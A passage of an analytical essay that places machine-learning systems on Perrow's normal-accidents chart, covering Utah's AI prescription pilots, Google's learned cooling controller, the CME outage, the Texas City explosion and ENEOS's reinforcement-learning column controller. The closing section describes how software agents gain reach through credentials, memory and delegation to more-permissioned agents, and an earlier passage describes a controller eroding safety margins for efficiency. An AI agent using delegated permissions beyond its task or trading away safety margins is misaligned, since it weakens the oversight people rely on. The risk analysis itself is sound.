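Prescriptions allow much more time. In December 2025 the company Doctronic began a pilot in Utah of an AI program that assesses requests to renew prescriptions. It asks the patient questions, checks their prescription history, and either recommends a renewal of up to 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. The program covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances and injections. As the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains, state and federal law do not technically allow AI to do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene.

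Under the original plan for Utah's pilot of Doctronic, an AI that renews prescriptions, doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and the AI would then handle that class alone (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). After seven months, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the AI was still advising doctors rather than prescribing by itself.

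In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests, and the first doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the recommended renewals. At that rate, 1,000 requests would include about 22 recommended renewals that neither doctor supported. In the next phase, doctors will check only 10 percent of cases, so about 19 of those 22 would go through unchecked.

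An unsupported renewal is not necessarily harmful, since the doctors may only have wanted a recent blood test. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to deceive the system might exploit. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

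Another Utah pilot goes further by letting AI write new prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health began offering these prescriptions in October, limited to eight acne medicines applied to the skin. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor will check at least 10 percent of prescriptions once a month.

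Each stage moves the human check later and makes it less complete. Suppose that the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a fault spoils one in 100. A doctor who checks 100 of them at the end of the month has about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one bad prescription:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

By then about ten patients will have received one. This is probably acceptable for acne cream, whose usual side effects are redness and dryness. Later review would be a poor safeguard for a drug that can cause serious harm within days. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar move to later review for a third company, August AI, which will refill long-term medicines. Pharmacists still dispense the drugs in these pilots, which leaves one buffer in place, but they may know little about the patient beyond the prescription.

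| | When a person checks | How soon a wrong output can do serious harm | Other buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis alert** | Before treatment | Hours, if staff rely on the alert | Examination, tests, colleagues |
| **Renewal with prior approval** | Before the pharmacy receives it | Usually days or weeks | Pharmacist, patient |
| **Renewal with later sampling** | Up to a month afterward, if at all | Usually days or weeks | Pharmacist, patient |
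| **Automated insulin** | Not for each dose | Hours or less | Dose limits, alarms, sugar, manual injection |

The table suggests that letting software act makes a system tightly coupled only if the check no longer comes before the harm.

### Whether hospitals are tightly coupled

In its note on *Normal Accidents*, AHRQ calls hospitals tightly coupled because some processes, once started, must finish within a certain time. This is true of surgery and heart attack treatment, but much less so of a ward where most patients are recovering or waiting for a test result.

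Richard Cook, a doctor who studied medical accidents, and the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a better account in a 2005 paper on what they called "going solid". The phrase comes from nuclear plants, where it describes a vessel that has filled completely with water, which the operators at Three Mile Island feared would happen. Cook and Rasmussen argued that health care had mostly been loosely coupled, with spare beds and staff to absorb a surge in patients, and that managers had removed much of this slack to save money. When intensive care is full, a patient who needs a bed there cannot leave the operating room until someone else leaves intensive care, so a small delay in one department can stop work in another.

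On this view, a hospital can be loosely coupled in the morning and tightly coupled by evening, and so can its decision-support software. A nurse with four patients can investigate a doubtful alert, but a nurse with ten may have to accept or dismiss it at a glance. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that slow human institutions loosen coupling. His argument therefore applies best to clinics and routine prescriptions, and least to a crowded emergency department, where clinicians may want the software's help most.

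### Many separate injuries from one fault

A faulty model would harm patients one at a time, often in different cities. Perrow's threshold of hundreds of deaths at once seems to exclude such harm. The exclusion makes sense for most medical accidents because, unlike a single explosion, separate injuries give people a chance to find the fault after the first few and prevent the rest.

The warning is useful only if someone connects the cases. Suppose that a faulty update to a sepsis model caused one extra death a month at each of 731 hospitals. The total would be more than 700 extra deaths a month, but each hospital would probably see nothing unusual. MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the sites in the 2026 study, recorded 168 in-hospital deaths among patients with sepsis in just under 13 months, or about 13 a month. That number would commonly vary by three or four through chance alone. The extra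 deaths would stand out only if someone combined the hospitals' records, just as mass stoppages of driverless cars don't show up in a company's averages.

This example probably overstates the danger from today's sepsis models. Nobody has shown that Epic's alerts save one life per hospital per month, and if they save few lives, a fault that silenced them would cause few deaths. A fault would be much more dangerous if clinicians had stopped looking for sepsis on their own, or if the software treated patients without a clinician's involvement.

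A single manufacturing fault in a medical device can harm people in many places. In November 2025 Abbott warned that about three million of its glucose sensors in the United States might give falsely low readings because of a problem on one production line. A person who trusts such a reading may skip insulin they need. Abbott had received reports worldwide of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths that might be connected to the fault. An automated pump using the same reading would reduce the insulin without the wearer's approval.

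Seven deaths are well below Perrow's threshold, and they did not happen all at once. Even hundreds of deaths from a similar fault would fall outside his definition if they were spread over a year. It is better to keep his threshold and record the shared fault separately, because the remedy is different. Towns near a chemical plant need distance and evacuation plans, while patients who depend on a shared model need someone to compare outcomes across hospitals quickly enough to catch a fault and withdraw the model.

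### Placement

The system here is one hospital or clinic, including its patients, staff, records, pharmacy and advisory software. For automated insulin, it is one wearer with a sensor, pump and phone. A supplier's model that also serves other hospitals is outside the system, but the table includes the risk of a fault shared across hospitals.

| | Interactions | Coupling | Catastrophic potential |
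|---|---|---|---|
| **Without machine learning** | Complex: many departments, indirect information and uncertain diagnoses | Loose in most clinics; tight in emergencies and when a hospital is full | Below Perrow's threshold |
| **Machine learning advising** | Complex, with new feedback between advice and records | Loose if clinicians have time to check; tighter if they accept advice by habit or rely on the absence of an alert | Below Perrow's threshold, though one shared fault could cause many separate deaths |
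| **Machine learning acting** | Complex: hidden links between software, devices and records | Moderate for routine prescriptions that a doctor reviews later; tight for insulin | Below Perrow's threshold, with a greater risk of many separate deaths if no one compares cases |

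## Machine-learning control of data-center cooling

In 2016 a machine-learning program was advising operators at Google's data centers on how to run the cooling equipment. The operators learned from its advice but found it laborious to carry out, so they asked for the program to adjust the equipment directly. In 2018 Google announced that it now did so. Utah's prescription pilots, by contrast, remove human checks in agreed stages. Google's program is one of the best-documented learned controllers running real machinery. A mistake would usually do no more than overheat a room of servers, though how much that matters depends on who relies on them.

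### How the plant works

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. Air handlers blow the warm air over coils of chilled water, which carries the heat to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine. The chiller passes the heat to a second loop of water, and outdoor cooling towers release the heat by evaporating some of that water. Pumps keep both loops moving. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the chillers' compressors and use outside air to cool the water, which engineers call free cooling.

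These machines constantly affect one another. If the tower fans work harder, they use more power but send colder water to the chillers, which then use less. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, call the interactions "complex, nonlinear", meaning that the effects are hard to calculate. This is different from Perrow's complexity, because an engineer who knows the plant expects the trade-off even if she cannot work out the best setting.

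But cooling plants do have hidden connections. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US research center, describe how the failure of one battery backup unit shut down all the chillers and water pumps. Staff noticed when the diesel generators started, and they began switching off computers to reduce the heat. When they wrote the slides, they still did not know why the failure had affected the chillers and pumps.

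### How quickly servers overheat

In a power cut, batteries normally keep the servers running long enough to shut down properly. Ibrahim (2013) explains that without cooling, the room meanwhile warms at a rate that depends on how much heat the air, water and equipment can absorb. Mission Critical's *Maintaining Cooling in a Hot Crisis* reports a study in which servers drawing 5 kilowatts per cabinet overheated and shut down within three minutes, and those drawing 10 kilowatts did so in less than one. According to FMLink's *Report looks at impact of power outages on data centers*, a seller of backup power systems paid for the study, so the seller had an interest in short times.

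Restarting the plant can take longer than that. In an example in Engineered Systems' *The Heat Is On But The CRACs Are Off*, full cooling returns after eight and a half minutes. By the placement formula, a data center is therefore tightly coupled with respect to a total loss of cooling, unless its designers have added buffers. Schneider Electric, which sells such equipment, recommends measures including backup power for the cooling machinery and stored cold water. It also notes that several efficiency trends, such as buying less spare cooling capacity, can make rooms heat up faster. The engineering firm Cundall says in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* that liquid-cooled systems tend to have an even smaller thermal buffer, because they handle far more heat.

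Partial failures are slower. If one chiller of several stops, operators may have hours to respond.

### From advice to direct control

The 2016 program used neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would not push the plant past its limits.

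Evans and Gao report that the program cut cooling energy by up to 40 percent. The saving for the whole building was much smaller because most of the electricity goes to the computers. They report a 15 percent reduction in PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1. In a building with a PUE of 1.20, that would lower the ratio to 1.17 and save 2.5 percent of all the electricity used.

Two years later, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that the program was controlling cooling at several data centers. Operators could still take over at any time. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) quotes the company's claim that no autonomous industrial control system had operated at this scale before.

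In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted the method for two other sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. They worked with Trane, which supplies building controls.

| | Role | Reported saving | Compared with | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2016** | Advising | Up to 40 percent of cooling energy | The same data center with the recommendations off | Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory |
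| **2018** | Acting | 12 percent at launch, about 30 percent nine months later | Past performance | Google and DeepMind |
| **2022** | Acting | 9 percent on the campus, 13 percent at the complex | Trane's rule-based controller | DeepMind, Google and Trane |

All of these figures come from organizations that built or supplied the systems. The 2022 comparison is the most convincing. The learned controller and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months, and the researchers compared only hours with similar weather and demand. They had also tuned Trane's rules beforehand, which made the rules a stronger baseline. The 2018 figure compares the controller with an earlier period, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of it.

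Two 2026 publications rely on these older results. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still cites the 2016 savings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work with Trane as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-center controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because Google may have used a form of predictive control. The controller's place on Perrow's chart is the same in either case, because both kinds of program learn from data how the plant will respond.

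### The control cycle

Google's controller and the one in the Trane experiments follow much the same cycle. The numbers below are from the Trane experiments.

1. Every five minutes, the program receives a snapshot of the plant from its sensors. It uses 50 readings, such as temperatures, flows and which machines are on.
2. It generates about 100,000 possible commands, each a combination of 12 settings. All of them obey 59 fixed limits on what the program may ask for.
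3. Ten neural networks predict how much energy each command would use and what it would do to 24 readings that must stay within bounds.
4. The program discards commands that might break those bounds and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. The plant's own control system checks the command against separate safety limits before carrying it out.

The fourth step takes uncertainty into account. The ten networks start from different random settings, so they disagree most about situations they have rarely seen. For an upper limit, a command passes only if:

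average prediction + spread of the predictions ≤ limit

If the water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks predict 44.2°F on average, the command passes when the spread of their predictions is 0.5 degrees but fails when it is 1 degree. In 5 percent of cycles, the program chooses a promising command with a less certain result in order to learn from it. It is therefore experimenting on a working plant, though only with commands that have passed the filter.

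The plant automatically returns to its ordinary rules if the controller breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance or finds no permitted command. People can also switch the controller off, and in the Trane experiments only a person could switch it back on. Returning to the ordinary rules is easy because they can run the plant indefinitely. Cooling water is also harmless compared with the contents of a distillation column, another system that learned controllers have run.

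### What the learned controller adds

In the Trane experiments, the first version of the model predicted energy use well, but its predictions did not respond to the commands it was supposed to evaluate. It had learned from less than a year of records, in which the rule-based controller kept many settings the same, so weather and demand were enough for a good prediction. The researchers found the fault, which an ordinary accuracy test would have missed, by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as an engineer would expect.

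The other problem involved a chiller whose sensor read 2°F too high, so a setpoint of 45°F actually produced water at 43°F. The controller learned to use a setpoint of 47°F, which produced water at the permitted 45°F and saved energy. If a technician then corrected the sensor, the same setpoint would produce water 2°F over the limit until the controller adjusted. Luo and colleagues do not report that this happened, but they did see readings jump after recalibration. A routine repair could disturb the plant through learned behavior that nobody had programmed, which is a complex interaction in Perrow's sense.

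Saving energy can also use up slack. Keeping water 2 degrees below its limit uses more power but gives operators a little more time if a chiller fails. A controller rewarded for efficiency will tend to remove that margin unless someone sets the limit to preserve it. Google deliberately kept its controller within a narrower range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings.

These effects are modest because the local limits would stop an extreme command. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) also reports safe control of temperature and airflow on a Google server floor after a few hours of learning. A fallback to ordinary rules protects against a bad controller, but it cannot restore a failed chiller.

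### The CME halt of November 2025

CME Group runs one of the world's largest futures exchanges from a data center in Aurora, Illinois. It sold the building to the data-center company CyrusOne in 2016 and rents space there. On the night of November 27, 2025, the cooling failed and trading stopped for more than ten hours, or over 11 according to The Financial Express' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME hit by hours-long outage* (2025).

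CyrusOne blamed human error. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded. CME added that the first repair attempts made matters worse and caused several chillers to fail. Indoor temperatures passed 100°F while it was freezing outside.

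No one has reported that a learned controller was at fault. The site seems to have had too little automation of any kind. Carrier Management reports that critical functions in the roughly 20-year-old building were not automated, and that industry executives thought basic automatic controls could have overridden the staff's mistakes. Ordinary care would have prevented the failure, so by Perrow's test it was a component failure accident.

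A learned controller might not have handled it well either. The trouble began when staff switched the towers to a winter operating mode, and Luo and colleagues found such changes difficult because each mode has its own settings and limits. They ran their tests between seasons, so the results provide little evidence about performance in a hard freeze. A fixed rule that blocks an unsafe changeover would be more dependable.

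Lack of time was not the main problem. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first warned clients at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time. CME announced the halt more than 16 hours later, at 8:41 p.m. CME also had a backup site near New York, but *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that CME decided not to switch because its information suggested the outage would be brief. As at Marshall, people had a buffer but didn't use it because they misdiagnosed the problem.

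### Moving the boundary

The accident damaged a cooling plant and interrupted a service if we draw the boundary around the Aurora building, but if we include the exchange, the accident also stopped trading in oil, gold, currencies and US government debt from Tokyo to London. The pumps and chillers are the same wherever we draw the boundary. Brookhaven's failure was arguably more sudden, since all its chillers and pumps stopped together, yet it interrupted only research computing.

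Cooling failures affect other users differently. In May 2026, an overheated Amazon data center in Virginia interrupted trading at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*. A month later, chillers failed at the data center of a hospital in Portsmouth, England, during record heat. ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026) reports that the hospital declared a critical incident and postponed some appointments and procedures. Neither account attributes the failure to a learned controller.

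A wider system boundary can also change the coupling. Amazon moved some customers' traffic to other buildings, so those customers were more loosely coupled to the cooling plant than the servers inside it were. Sometimes the substitutes people expect are missing. When a power fault and then a cooling failure hit a Google data center in the Netherlands in July 2026, some cloud services were out for almost 15 hours. ServerNews notes that Google advises customers to spread their work across several zones, but some of its own important services had depended on the affected zone.

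A reasonable rule is to include within the boundary any user that has no working substitute and would suffer serious harm before the cooling returns. By this rule, CME belonged inside the boundary that night because it left its backup site unused. A placement can therefore become outdated when a new tenant moves in, even if nobody touches the cooling equipment. Engineers who approve a learned controller for a building full of research computers should reassess it before a hospital or an exchange rents the space.

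### Placement

The system here consists of one data center's cooling plant, controller, servers, staff and backup power. It excludes the people and organizations that use the servers. Including a futures exchange that uses them would raise the financial stakes to those described under algorithmic trading, and including a hospital would put patients at risk, though probably not hundreds at once.

| | Interactions | Coupling | Catastrophic potential |
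|---|---|---|---|
| **Without machine learning** | Moderately complex: many feedback loops, shared water and power | Tight if all cooling stops, with minutes to respond; looser for partial failures | Below Perrow's threshold: equipment and service at stake |
| **Machine learning advising** | Moderately complex | Unchanged: operators have time to reject a recommendation | Below Perrow's threshold |
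| **Machine learning acting** | Slightly more complex: learned habits can interact with repairs | Little changed while local limits and ordinary control work; tighter if the controller uses up thermal margin | Below Perrow's threshold |

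## Machine-learning control of chemical plants

Like a data center's cooling plant, a chemical plant is full of pumps, valves and heat exchangers, but its pipes may hold flammable liquids or poisonous gases. Perrow classed chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled long before any had a learned controller, and Wolf later found more accidents at refineries that combined both properties. Comparing two distillation columns is the best way to judge how much a learned controller adds to this complexity and coupling. One, at a Texas refinery, overflowed in 2005 under human control, and the other, in Japan, has had a learned controller since 2022.

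### How a distillation column works

A distillation column is a tower that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Pumps feed the mixture in near the middle, and a heater at the bottom boils part of it. Vapor carries the lower-boiling substance up through a series of trays, while the higher-boiling liquid runs down. At the top, a condenser turns the vapor back into liquid. Operators draw off some of this liquid as product and return the rest, called reflux, to the column.

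Adjusting one part of a distillation column disturbs several others. If an operator adds heat, more vapor rises, the pressure goes up and the liquid level at the bottom falls. The extra vapor condenses and some of it returns as reflux, which cools the upper trays and reaches the bottom some minutes later. An operator who has already corrected for the falling level may then find that the correction was too large.

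Many columns save energy by using the hot liquid leaving the bottom to warm the cold feed. This adds another loop, because a change in the outflow also changes the temperature inside the column. It is Perrow's waste-heat example within a single unit.

Simple controllers handle most of this work, each moving one valve to hold one reading at a target. More advanced software uses a mathematical model of the process to coordinate several of them. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, says that experienced operators often have to take over from both, for example when rain suddenly cools the equipment.

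### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traced it to a 170-foot column that separated light from heavy hydrocarbons. According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the accident began when operators restarted the column after a month of maintenance. The refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had calculated that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal operation.

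The night shift partly filled the column and then stopped. In the morning, the staff misunderstood one another about which storage tanks were full, and the operator at the control board closed the valve that drained the bottom of the column. Feed began to flow into the column again at 9:51 a.m., and almost no liquid came out for the next three hours.

The level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the column. Once the instrument was submerged, its reading depended on the density of the liquid rather than the level. The liquid became less dense as the furnace heated it, so the reading fell while the column filled.

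| Time | Instrument reading | Level this implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **11:16 a.m.** | 93 percent | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| **11:50 a.m.** | 88 percent | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| **12:42 p.m.** | 80 percent | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| **1:04 p.m.** | 78 percent | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The operator expected the level to drop as the column warmed up, so the reading looked normal. A separate alarm should have sounded at 7.9 feet but never did.

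At 12:42 the operator became concerned that nothing was leaving the column and began to open the drain valve. Hot liquid started to flow out at 12:59. It passed through the heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, which quickly heated the column above the feed inlet. The liquid there expanded and began to boil. By 1:04 more liquid was leaving than entering, yet the level kept rising, and at 1:14 liquid spilled over the top into the vapor pipe.

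The weight of the liquid in that pipe forced open three relief valves 148 feet below. Over six minutes they released about 51,900 gallons into a drum whose vent stack was open to the air. The drum filled, and liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a flammable cloud. The cloud exploded at 1:20, most likely because an idling truck backfired. All 15 people killed were contractors in or near office trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

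### What was unforeseen and what BP had neglected

The last 15 minutes fit Perrow's idea of a complex interaction. Draining an overfull column is the right response, and few operators would expect it to speed up the overflow. The falling level reading was as misleading as the valve light at Three Mile Island, although engineers had long written about false level readings in distillation columns.

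But by Perrow's test, this was a component failure accident. The heat exchanger could cause an overflow only because the column was nearly full, and BP had neglected almost all the safeguards that should have kept it from filling. Supervisors knew that the level instrument needed repair but postponed the work to stay on schedule. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for several years. The day before the restart, a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the alarms because there was no time. Eight serious releases from the same stack had not led to an investigation. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, which burns escaping gas safely, but the company chose a cheaper option.

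Better arithmetic could also have prevented it. At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the column and 4,100 leaving. The second figure was wrong, since the drain valve was closed, but even these numbers showed that the column was filling:

20,000 − 4,100 = 15,900 barrels a day ≈ 27,800 gallons an hour

The column held about 910 gallons per foot of height, so the level should have been rising by about 30 feet an hour. The control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the difference. A fixed rule that compared the two flows with the level reading would have exposed the contradiction well before noon.

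The startup procedure also called for leaving the drain valve under automatic control, with a target of 50 percent. The reading stayed above 75 percent all morning, so even with a faulty instrument, a simple controller would probably have kept the valve open. Texas City is therefore a strong case for automation, but mostly for ordinary automation rather than machine learning.

The column was loosely coupled while it filled and became tightly coupled once it overflowed. The staff had more than three hours to notice the problem, but once the relief valves opened, they had about six minutes before the explosion. They learned of the geyser less than a minute before it ignited.

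### The controller at Yokkaichi

The Japanese column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi. It belonged to the chemical company JSR, whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Conventional controllers already ran much of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They aimed to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure, and to save steam by using as much waste heat as possible.

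Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a program that learns such a task by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method also used in the simulated power grids. It was trained on a simulator of the column that engineers built from the plant's design and operating data. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* says that Yokogawa's method can produce a working controller in only about 30 learning trials.

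The engineers then compared the controller's choices with past records, including those from times when the plant had problems, and with live data. If they could not explain its behavior, they sent it back for more training. For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted. After that, it began to move the valves itself.

The controller ran for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, without a manual takeover or any product below standard. At the old rate of one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have adjusted the valves 3,360 times. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023 after about a year of further use, and in 2026 a company manager said it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

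The main measured benefit is a 40 percent cut in the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level in the column, not in the plant's total energy use (Yokogawa, 2023). The companies compared the controller with earlier manual operation. Google and Trane's experiments were a fairer test because they alternated two controllers from day to day. Yokogawa also says the controller helps prevent human error, but gives no count of errors before or after.

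Yokogawa's accounts are not entirely consistent. In 2023 the company said the same model had remained in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but its *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version of the model that started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. The difference matters because a controller that needs retraining after maintenance also needs to be checked again.

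Four years of routine operation is good evidence that a learned controller can run one well-chosen column, but little evidence of how it would handle rare emergencies, which may not have occurred in that time.

### Interlocks as a limit on learned control

The controller at Yokkaichi works inside several layers of protection, as Google's cooling controller does. The ENEOS manager said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Fixed rules limit the controller's commands. The plant kept its existing alarms, interlocks, emergency shutoff devices and fire protection, and operators can switch the program off and return to conventional control.

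An interlock can protect the plant even when the controller is wrong, but it needs its own working sensor. An interlock at Texas City that relied on the faulty level instrument would have received the same wrong reading as the operator. A protective device also has to leave the plant in a safe state. BP's relief valves opened as intended and protected the column, but they sent its contents into a drum that could not hold them.

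Interlocks can also influence how a plant is run before they trip. The Texas City furnace had a device that shut it down if too little liquid flowed through, because its tubes could overheat. No similar device protected the column from overfilling. Operators knew that a low level in the column could stop the startup, so they habitually kept the level high. In 15 of the 19 startups up to and including the last one, the liquid rose above the instrument's range. A controller could learn the same habit if it were penalized for each shutdown or trained to imitate those operators. Engineers should therefore check that the plant has protection at both ends of the range before they let a controller learn to avoid shutdowns at one end.

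### From one column to a whole plant

Yokogawa now wants to make such controllers easier to produce. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) outlines a service in which an AI program builds the simulator from two years of a plant's records. This could save months of engineering, but records of normal operation contain few emergencies. A simulator built from them might be least accurate in conditions such as a flooded column, where the controller most needs training.

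In 2025, Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that multiple learned controllers were running part of the Fadhili gas plant, where they help remove acidic gases from natural gas. The companies reported savings in steam, electricity and chemicals. As with Yokkaichi, this account comes from the supplier and the owner, and Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's 2026 article. Companies have little reason to publicize a controller they tried and switched off, so the published successes do not show how often such projects fail.

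A controller for one column adds few new links, because it reads the same instruments and moves the same valves as the operators did. But the one at Yokkaichi saves steam by using more waste heat, which makes the column more dependent on the process that supplies that heat. The effect is probably small as long as steam can replace the waste heat.

A controller that coordinates several units can be a common-mode connection, through which a fault passes between units that no pipe connects. Suppose that one controller divides heat among a reactor and two columns, and that a sensor on the reactor reads too low. The controller might send the reactor more heat and leave too little for the columns. The columns' operators would see the product getting worse even though both columns were working properly.

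Interlocks on each unit would still help, but they could also spread a shutdown. If one column shuts down, the next may lose its heat source and shut down too, much as the protective devices at Spanish power plants disconnected one plant after another. A well-designed controller might prevent this by predicting the loss of heat and slowing the other units gradually. Engineers would have to test this in a simulator that includes shutdowns and failed sensors.

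The staff at Yokkaichi would like to use the controller for the next stage, polymerization, which turns butadiene into rubber. They expect this to be harder, and it could also be more dangerous, because polymerization releases heat, and a reaction that gets too hot speeds up and releases more. Separate controllers for the column and the reactor would be easier to approve than a single controller that makes trade-offs between them.

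### Human error and lost practice

Supporters of automation argue that it removes human error, since a program does not get tired or misread a colleague's note. They can find plenty of evidence at Texas City. The night shift left a vague note in the logbook, and supervisors and operators misunderstood each other about the tanks. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were probably exhausted. One person ran the control board for three units, although an earlier review had recommended a second person for startups.

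But many of the errors at Texas City were made away from the control board. A learned controller would not have repaired the level instrument, connected the stack to a flare or moved the trailers. It would also have had some of the operators' problems, because it would have received the same false reading.

The main objection to automating the routine work is that operators lose the practice they need when automation fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate the easy tasks and leave operators the difficult ones, then expect them to take over in an emergency with skills they no longer use.

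The best evidence on how automation affects operators' skills comes from aviation. In a 2014 study led by Stephen Casner of NASA, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their manual flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. The study was small and did not test plant operators, but the staff at Texas City also needed to recognize a failed instrument.

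Nobody appears to have measured whether operators at Yokkaichi have lost skill. During the 35-day test, several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the program, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They are now comfortable with it, and the staff say they can learn new techniques by watching it. But the program can adjust two valves at the same time, which the staff say a person cannot do, so an operator who takes over has to run the column differently. Employees who joined after 2022 may never have run it by hand on an ordinary day.

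Operators can lack practice even at a plant without a learned controller. The operator at the Texas City control board had handled four startups in five years, and BP had cut its central training staff from 28 people to eight. BP also had no simulators on which operators could practice for unusual situations. A learned controller could help indirectly, because the simulator used to train it can also train operators. A plant could also schedule regular shifts under manual control, although it would use more steam during them.

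These measures cost money, and a company that has just automated a job may prefer to cut staff. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published by the CSB in March 2025, reports that only one of the agency's 26 recommendations remained open. That recommendation is for federal regulators to require a safety review before a plant makes organizational changes such as budget or staffing cuts. The existing rule covers changes to technology and equipment, so an American plant would have to review a new controller, but not necessarily the loss of the operators it replaced.

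### How many people a plant could kill

Texas City was one of the worst American industrial accidents in decades, but its 15 deaths were far below Perrow's threshold, which Bhopal far exceeded.

Circumstances can also keep the number of deaths low. *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of a 1974 explosion that destroyed a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, and part of the nearby town. It happened on a Saturday, when few employees were at work and many residents were out shopping. In 2019, explosions at a butadiene plant in Port Neches, Texas, forced more than 50,000 people to leave their homes, although nobody died.

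Keeping smaller stocks of hazardous chemicals and siting plants farther from homes would reduce the possible number of deaths more reliably than better control would, because a learned controller does not change what is in the tanks. But smaller stocks can tighten the coupling between units, since a tank between two processes lets one continue for a while after the other stops. Owners would therefore have to weigh less severe accidents against having less time to recover when one unit stops.

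### Placement

The system here is one chemical plant or refinery, including its columns, reactors, storage tanks, safety devices and control room, and everyone working on the site. It excludes suppliers and customers, but the estimate of catastrophic potential includes people living nearby.

| | Interactions | Coupling | Catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without machine learning** | Complex: shared heat, recycled streams and indirect readings | Tight, though some faults take hours to build up | Hundreds or thousands of deaths possible at plants with large stocks of toxic or explosive material near people |
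| **Machine learning advising** | Complex | Slightly looser if it reveals a slow fault in time; unchanged if it relies on the same faulty instruments | Unchanged |
| **Machine learning acting** | Little changed for one column; more complex if one controller coordinates several units | Little changed behind independent interlocks; tighter if it uses up spare heat or stock, or if operators can no longer take over | Unchanged |

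## Software agents with broad permissions

Before engineers switched on the learned controller at Yokkaichi, they knew which two valves it could move. A software agent is a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks through tools and accounts, and there is no similarly short list of the actions it might take. If a company asks an agent to fix a fault, the agent chooses which files to open, which commands to run and which outside services to contact. The agent's position on Perrow's chart depends mostly on what its accounts allow it to change.

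### What gives an agent reach

An agent works in a loop. The language model reads the task and the results so far, then produces the next step, usually a call to a tool such as a command line, a browser or a database connection. Other software carries out the call and returns the result to the model.

An agent's reach depends on its credentials, its memory and any other agents it can call on, as well as its tools. Credentials include passwords and tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password. A token gives the same rights to an employee, a script or an agent. Memory carries notes, including mistaken ones, from one task to the next. An agent that can pass work to a second agent with wider permissions can in effect use those permissions too.

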